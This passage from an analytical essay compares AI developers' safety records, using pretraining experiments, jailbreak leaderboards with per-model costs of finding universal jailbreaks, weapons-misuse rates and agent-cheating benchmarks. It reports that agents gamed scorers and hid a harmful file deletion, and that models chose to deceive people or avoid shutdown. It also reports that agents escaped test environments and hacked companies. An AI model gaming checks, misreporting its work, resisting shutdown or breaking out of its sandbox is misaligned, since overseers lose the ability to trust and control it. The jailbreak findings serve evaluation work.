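Researchers can rule out many of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Held and colleagues varied size while matching their models' computing power and basic design, so differences in release date, filters or post-training can't explain their results. Public checkpoints such as Olmo 3's let outsiders see which training stage changed a model's behaviour, although the Instruct and Think versions still differ in both data and goals.

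Experiments on safety data test the claim of neglect more directly. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. They then gave all six the same post-training.

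After supervised fine-tuning, the copies differed by only about a point on refusals, capability and following instructions. Preference training for general helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the one trained on safety text. The other kinds of text gave little or no protection, and the safety text helped only if it came last. A second model family showed the same pattern.

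The protection almost vanished when the safety text was a tiny share of what the model had already been trained on. At the start of the experiment, 500 million tokens was about 1% of the model's earlier training. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion, but Lu and colleagues had only 219 million distinct tokens of safety text. If the share is what matters, a developer that keeps the same safety data while training on more text will get less protection from it, so safety could lag in heavily trained models even if the developer hasn't cut any safety data.

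In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They had each model choose between two actions in situations where an AI might deceive people or avoid being shut down. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, at about 1% of the training data, cut this to 9%. Removing most existing text about AI instead cut it to 31%.

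The invented documents described situations much like those in the questions, so part of the improvement could have come from having seen similar cases. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on separate questions with no matching documents. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still lower, at 9% against 34%. Average performance on seven capability tests dropped by at most four points. Choosing the better of two written options is easier than behaving well as an agent, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

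Both experiments show that developers can improve safety through data, without changing a model's size and with only modest sacrifices, which supports the critics' view that such remedies exist. However, neither experiment varied both model size and the amount of safety data, as a test of the small-model argument requires. Suppose attacks succeed against a small model 20% of the time and a large one 30% of the time. If doubling the safety data brings both down to 12%, the large model only lacked safety data. If the small model falls to 12% and the large one only to 28%, safety is harder to teach at the larger size. If the large model reaches 12% but loses ten points in mathematics, the developer faces a trade-off between safety and capability.

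### Why a clean size effect wouldn't reveal a motive

If researchers train a family of models with one recipe and the largest still does worst, they have shown that the recipe achieves less at that size. The result can't show that a company gave its flagship less effort, because the researchers treated every model the same. It would support neglect only with evidence that developers knew about the problem, or should have known, and didn't adjust their training.

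Attributing the difference to commercial pressure requires a further inference. Olmo 3 comes from a nonprofit, yet its preference training also made models less safe. Shared practices, such as using the same public preference datasets, could produce that result at both companies and nonprofits. Jindal and colleagues attribute differences between model families to how highly each developer prioritised safety, but their evidence is conversations with the finished models, which don't show what anyone at those companies intended.

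## Do equally capable models from different developers differ in safety?

If a small model and a large one differ in safety, it is hard to tell whether the cause is their capability or what their developers did about safety. Comparing equally capable models from different developers largely avoids this problem. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of hard problems, but attackers get harmful help from one 2% of the time and from the other 40% of the time. Models this capable may be hard to protect, but both developers faced that difficulty and one overcame it. Capability can't explain the gap, so the developers' choices are a likelier cause.

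The better model also shows that a rate of 2% is achievable at that level of capability, but not what the developer spent or gave up to achieve it. The comparison also doesn't help critics who rely on small models, because a careless developer may neglect its small and large models equally.

### How much does capability explain?

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reports that capability scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The rest includes measurement error as well as developers' choices. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies credits to engineering investment, although the testers eventually jailbroke every model.

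Models with similar knowledge of dangerous chemistry also differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that models' scores varied little on a test of this knowledge. On a separate test, 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful chemistry requests, while 25% refused fewer than 40%.

In July, F5 Labs (2026) found a similar contrast among flagship models. The models' average capability scores fell between roughly 38% and 53%, but their scores on its security index ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but scored only 47 on security. F5 Labs is part of a company that sells security products and benefits from showing that many models are insecure, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

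### The price of defeating a safeguard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured these differences in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 they tried 1,500 attacks on flagship models from four companies, requesting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

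Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests in each of the five areas. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tested it on 24 more there, and if it worked on half of those, they tested it on the full set of 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72, which would make it a reusable tool.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
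|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Someone picking attacks at random would need about 16 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. Claude and GPT may also have universal jailbreaks, even though none were found in 1,000 attacks. If one attack in 333 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no successful attack about 5% of the time. The $14,000 figure is therefore a minimum, which would rise if further testing found nothing.

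*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, says the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. That is true of Grok, which was at least 240 times cheaper to break than the two strongest models, but Gemini was only about 50 times cheaper. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

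The automated scoring probably understates how often attacks succeed. On 600 answers that people also labelled, the automated judges missed almost a quarter of the successful attacks but counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. They missed similar shares for Gemini and for Grok 4.3, the earlier version used in that check, so these errors are unlikely to explain the gaps between models.

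Earlier models from the same companies produced similar results. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In biology, ten of the expert attacks worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker in the other four areas, so xAI may have worked on biology in particular.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so "held" has a narrow meaning here. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that testers at GAO, the US government's audit office, got workable attack plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that spring, each in less than 12 hours. They used earlier versions and needed only one plan from each, which is much easier to get than a method that works on most requests.

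Government pressure may also have contributed to Claude's result. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June over a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic addressed the problem, and FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later. But the restrictions didn't apply to Opus 4.8, which also withstood the testing.

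### Agents that cheat

Model safety involves more than refusing dangerous requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tests 54 models on chemical and biological misuse and 20 on how often they cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks.

On misuse, the tracker reports the chance that a single attack gets through.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
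|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attackers can try repeatedly, so a fourfold difference between these rates matters even though both are low. If every attempt were independent, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Neon and 50 on Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some requests are much harder than others.

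*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test in which each agent worked through 25 scenarios, with five repeats. In each scenario, the agent could satisfy the scoring system by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

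| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An agent tidying up shared files wouldn't trigger a filter for dangerous topics, so this test is a better guide than jailbreak scores to how developers trained the models themselves. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the best few models is unreliable. But the gap between 4% and 51% is much too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

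The results also differ widely between models from the same company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at least three times as often as any Gemini 4 model, and Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, so one model is a poor guide to a developer's effort. The large changes between versions suggest that developers can reduce cheating without making their models less capable, though Gray Swan's scores can't show which training changes were responsible.

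No company leads on everything. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to instructions hidden in an agent's inputs, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Most developers' models share some weaknesses. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a 34-point gap between the average scores of the safest and least safe commercial models. The gap between types of harm was about twice as large. On average, models behaved safely 95.7% of the time on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. When nearly every developer does badly on the same kind of request, shared training habits or an unclear standard may explain this better than one company's neglect.

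### Small and large models side by side

The published tables allow only a few comparisons by size. The clearest come from the August edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), where higher scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Average capability | Security index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9% | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 94.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.7% | 97.6 |
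| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.7% | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 16.6% | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.6% | 91.7 |

Anthropic's most capable model scored more than twice as high on capability as its least capable one, but the security scores of the company's models all fell within 3.3 points of each other. Haiku scored higher on security than the larger Opus and slightly lower than Fable. In July, flagship models from different companies differed by 77 points on the same security index. A model's developer was therefore a much better guide to its security than its size was.

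All six models scored above 90, so the test may have been too easy to show real differences between them. The capability column may also be unreliable for small models. F5 Labs rated nano slightly more capable than mini, but mini did better on all three benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both.

Among open models, the smaller version sometimes did worse on security. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* ranked 31 models on capability and security. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came sixth on capability and 28th on security, while the larger V4-Pro came tenth on capability and 22nd on security. MiniMax-M3, another open model, did reasonably well on both, coming ninth on capability and tenth on security.

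### What the refusals cost

FAR.AI's test used only harmful requests, so a company could have stopped every attack by refusing to discuss chemistry, biology or computer security at all.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also counts refusals of harmless requests. It covers 56 models and combines five tests, one of which disguises harmful requests with common techniques. The overall score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first. Artificial Analysis also plots the index against its measure of intelligence, so readers can compare equally capable models.

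The weights can decide the ranking. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the scores are

A: (2 × 99 + 70) / 3 ≈ 89.3
B: (2 × 90 + 95) / 3 ≈ 91.7

and B wins. If refusals count four times as much, A wins by 93.2 to 91.0. A hospital and a company worried about terrorism could reasonably choose different weights, so the two shares are more useful than the total.

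The index initially covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. That makes it fairer to developers with different values, but a good score doesn't mean a model is safe in general. Nvidia and Microsoft, which develop models themselves, helped draw up the list of risks behind the index.

### Filters, expertise and customers

Differences in safety between developers' models don't all come from differences in effort. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their companies' own services, filters included, and open models on its own computers without filters. This is a fair test of how much protection the public gets, because a determined attacker can download an open model and leave the filter out. But it can understate the effort of open developers, who may have built a good filter that they can't force people to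 use.

Davies found open models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Part of that gap comes from releasing a model openly, which also has benefits, so that part shouldn't count as neglect of safety training.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, tried to remove the effect of providers' filters by excluding requests that were blocked before they reached the model. It found that open models matched leading closed ones on standard safety benchmarks. But this method can favour open models. Suppose a filter blocks the 80 most blatant of 100 harmful requests, and the closed model behind it refuses 15 of the remaining 20. The closed model scores 75%, although only 5 of the 100 requests get a harmful answer. An open model that refuses 85 of the full 100 scores 85% but gives 15 harmful answers, three times as many.

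FAR.AI's comparison avoids most of this difficulty because all four companies run their own models and could add whatever filters they liked. Their expertise may still differ. Anthropic introduced layered defences in May 2025 and OpenAI did so in July, and Timm and colleagues think that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company that started later might have weaker safeguards even if it now spends as much.

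Lack of expertise could explain Grok's safety results more easily than Gemini's. Olson estimated that xAI had only two or three full-time safety staff, although a company of its size could hire more. Google has had large AI research teams for years.

Companies may also make different choices because their customers differ. A company that sells to banks has good reason to prevent embarrassing answers, while one that advertises fewer restrictions may lose users when its model refuses requests. These commercial reasons wouldn't excuse weak protection against mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI's requests also had few legitimate uses, although its reviewers disagreed about some of the requests on chemistry and explosives.

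A developer can train its models to refuse misuse by customers very well and still pay too little attention to what its own agents do in testing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July, the same month that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried.

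### Difficulty or choice?

Along with its leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if attackers can't use a set of well-known techniques, or easily found combinations of them, to get reliable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, and concludes that security today depends on choice rather than on the limits of technology.

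FAR.AI is right that these weaknesses aren't inevitable in frontier models. Two companies had used publicly described methods to fix them in models at least as capable as their rivals', according to F5 Labs' August scores and rankings. Both companies compete as hard as anyone for customers, so competition alone doesn't force a company to accept weak safeguards.

The claim that it is simply a choice goes further than the evidence. Timm and colleagues expect that developers can meet the standard without much burden, but they didn't measure the money, delay or wrongly refused requests involved. Adapting a published method to another company's model can still take months. FAR.AI also both wrote the standard and ran the tests, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that experts haven't agreed on how to judge safeguards.

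Whether a weak safeguard shows neglect also depends on when it was released. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as having doubted until recently that effective defences against this kind of misuse were possible. If a specialist with a decade of experience had such doubts, it would be unfair to treat every weak safeguard from 2024 as neglect. By July 2026, at least those companies as rich as Google had much less excuse for weak safeguards.

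Grok's later scores suggest that a company can close much of the gap within months. Grok 4.3 scored 16 on F5 Labs' security index in July, while a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with 93. The index may have changed between editions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the rise from last among the flagship models to third place is evidence that xAI is able to protect a model of that ability.

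Grok 4.7 nevertheless cheated in half of its runs on Gray Swan's test. xAI had seen public rankings of jailbreak resistance for months before that model came out, but Gray Swan didn't launch its tracker until December. This pattern would be expected if developers work hardest on the faults that outsiders can see, though one company's scores aren't enough to show that the rankings caused the improvement.
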